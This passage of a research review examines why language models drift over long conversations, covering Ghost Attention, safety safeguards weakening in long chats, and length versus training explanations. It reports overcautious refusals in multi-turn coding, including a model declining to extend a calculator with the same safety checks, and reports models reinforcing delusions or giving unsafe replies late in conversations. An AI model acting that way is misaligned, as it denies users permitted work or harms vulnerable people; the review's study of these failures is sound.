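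Models can also drift during coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long sessions in which an agent writes software, and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in tone and in how the model described itself. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither a model's family nor whether it reasons before answering predicted how much it drifted. The sessions ran to as many as 1,500 steps, which may be why the results look worse than those for ordinary coding chats.

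### Ghost Attention

Meta's researchers met the problem of forgotten instructions in 2023, when they were building the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). Early versions that had been through reinforcement learning tended to forget an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. The remedy, called Ghost Attention, produced training data in which the model kept to the instruction:

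1. Take a conversation and attach the instruction to every user message.
2. Have the current model write replies. With the instruction always next to the latest question, it follows it.
3. Remove the instruction from every user message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result, counting only the last reply and ignoring errors on everything before it.

The model thus learns to follow an instruction from many turns ago as if it had just been given. The last step avoids training on earlier assistant messages that don't match the new reply. The researchers built the instructions by combining hobbies, languages and public figures at random, and shortened half of them, for example to "Figure: Napoleon".

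Meta reports that the model then stayed consistent for more than 20 turns, until the conversation reached the maximum length the model could process. It also followed an instruction to always answer in haiku, a kind of instruction it had not been trained on.

The method needed no human examples of consistency. The model could already play Napoleon when every message reminded it to, and fine-tuning extended that ability to messages without a reminder. Chen and colleagues' training for split requests also uses a model's good answers to an easy prompt to improve its answers in a conversation.

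Ghost Attention is fairly good evidence that training on conversations can fix forgetting, because the model and the length of its conversations stayed the same. The evidence would be better if Meta had also tried the same amount of extra fine-tuning without earlier turns. In every training example, the first instruction still applied at the end, so the model practiced following an instruction but never dropping it. Meta suggested adding conversations in which the instruction changes.

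### Safeguards in long conversations

Safety training on single prompts, which teaches assistants to respond carefully to some requests and decline others, transfers imperfectly to conversations. A model that responds well to a message on its own may respond worse to the same message after a long exchange.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first expresses an intention to die, but much later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company didn't say how often this happened or how much of the training had used single prompts.

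Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that rates technology for families, assessed chatbots as a source of mental health support for teenagers. It similarly concluded that strong performance on single messages masked failures over several turns.

Two months after the August statement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported results on a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable, but didn't specify whether that means 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. The difference is large because a small chance of failure in each reply adds up over a long conversation.

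OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a further update for risks that become clear only over time. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company gives no starting rates, so these figures don't show how many failures remain.

The concern in August was that the model stopped applying a limit it had applied before. The May update addresses a different problem, in which the model ignored earlier signs of danger and so treated a late message as harmless. Applying the same values throughout a conversation sometimes requires responding differently to the same words. OpenAI also introduced short notes, kept for a limited time, that carry signs of danger from one conversation to another.

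Figures for other developers' models are harder to interpret. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of an Anthropic report, gives appropriate-response rates of 94% for Claude Mythos Preview and 64% for Claude Opus 4.6 in multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm. But it attributes the difference to updated graders, so the two rates may not be comparable.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit, examined how chatbots respond to users with delusional beliefs. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o but still showed substantial bad behaviour. Conversations with nearly the same average amount of bad behaviour developed very differently from turn to turn, so an average can hide behaviour that worsens late in a conversation. Results also differed greatly between the chat interface and the API, which most researchers use. This is a reason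 to be cautious about nearly all automated tests of finished assistants.

A user would find a model that becomes too strict during a conversation just as inconsistent as one that drops its limits. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports no refusals when 32 models received programming tasks as single prompts. When the same tasks were spread over three exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of the time and o3 0.8%. In one case, Claude wrote a safe calculator and then refused to extend it to run other programs, even with the same safety checks.

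### Length or lack of practice

All this decline could instead occur because long inputs are hard for models, however they were trained. TurnWise scores also fall as conversations grow longer, which is consistent with either explanation.

The case for length starts from how these models read. For each word fragment it writes, a model spreads a fixed total of attention over everything before it. If fragment $i$ has a relevance score $s_i$, its share is

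$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose an instruction has 20 fragments, each with ten times the weight of an ordinary one. With 200 ordinary fragments in the conversation, the instruction gets $200/400$, or half of the attention. With 20,000, it gets $200/20{,}200$, about 1%. Real models have many layers that each divide attention differently, but the instruction still competes with the rest of the conversation for attention. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues proposed this sort of decay as a cause of drift in their 2024 study.

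The formula also shows that length isn't the only factor, because training can change the relevance scores. In Meta's illustrations of Ghost Attention, the model trained with it attends strongly to "Act as Oscar Wilde" for much more of the conversation than the model trained without it.

Rawal and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether length alone hurts performance. They compared three versions of each programming task: a single prompt, a conversation that built up to the same program over three exchanges, and a control in which the first two exchanges were about unrelated tasks. The control had about twice as much prompt text as the real conversation. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct and secure code for 57% of the single prompts, 58% of the controls and 39% of the real conversations. Some open models did slightly worse in the control than on single prompts. Qwen3 8B, for example, fell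 by 6 points in the control and by 12 in the real conversations.

So the model struggled because it had to use what was said earlier. *SysBench* (2024) similarly found that models' attention to a developer's instructions and their compliance with them both fell faster when the user's messages depended on one another than when they were separate. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found that MultiChallenge scores showed no visible trend with the number of turns.

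All these conversations are short, however, and length could still matter in long ones. *SEQUOR* has evidence on both sides. After forty exchanges, models followed a new instruction about as well as they had followed the first one, which suggests that length itself isn't the problem. But they then often stopped following the new instruction sooner than they had the first, so a long history may make models stop following instructions sooner. For some models, the earliest instruction may have dropped out of the text they could read. That can't have happened in the version with random changes, where every instruction in force was at most 15 exchanges old, and accuracy still fell by 27%.

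*FronTalk* (2026) tests models on building websites over several turns, where the history can exceed 100,000 tokens. When the researchers limited Claude Sonnet 4's outputs to 10,000 tokens instead of 30,000 to shorten the history, its score on one measure rose from 42.0 to 47.8. It scored 76.1 with a single turn, so shortening the history closed about a sixth of the gap. In *ContextEcho*, replacing a long history with a summary didn't reliably undo persona drift, but restating the instruction helped.

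A model's own earlier replies are another possible cause, as they are when a request arrives in pieces. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replayed real conversations with four models and gave them different amounts of the history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better answers than keeping it in full. In one case, a user who had received code for one method of grouping data asked for another. The model copied a setting from its old reply that didn't suit the new method, but wrote correct code without that reply in the history.

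This doesn't fully separate the causes, because a summary is both shorter than a reply and worded differently. Hiding earlier replies is also a poor remedy for inconsistency, since a model can't stay consistent with statements it can't see. When a user says the second reference doesn't work, the model needs to see the list it wrote. It has to use its earlier replies without copying them, and single-turn data doesn't train it to do that.

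Length alone is therefore a poor explanation of the decline, at least in short and medium conversations. But these experiments don't establish that a lack of dialogue training is the cause, because only Ghost Attention changed the training. The two explanations are also hard to separate because single-turn examples are often short, so adding conversations also gives a model practice with longer inputs. A fair test would train one copy of a model on long single prompts, with a rule at the top and a request at the bottom, and another on conversations of the same length. If the first copy kept the ten o'clock rule just as well, practice with length would be enough for standing instructions, though that copy would still have had no practice staying consistent with its own earlier replies.
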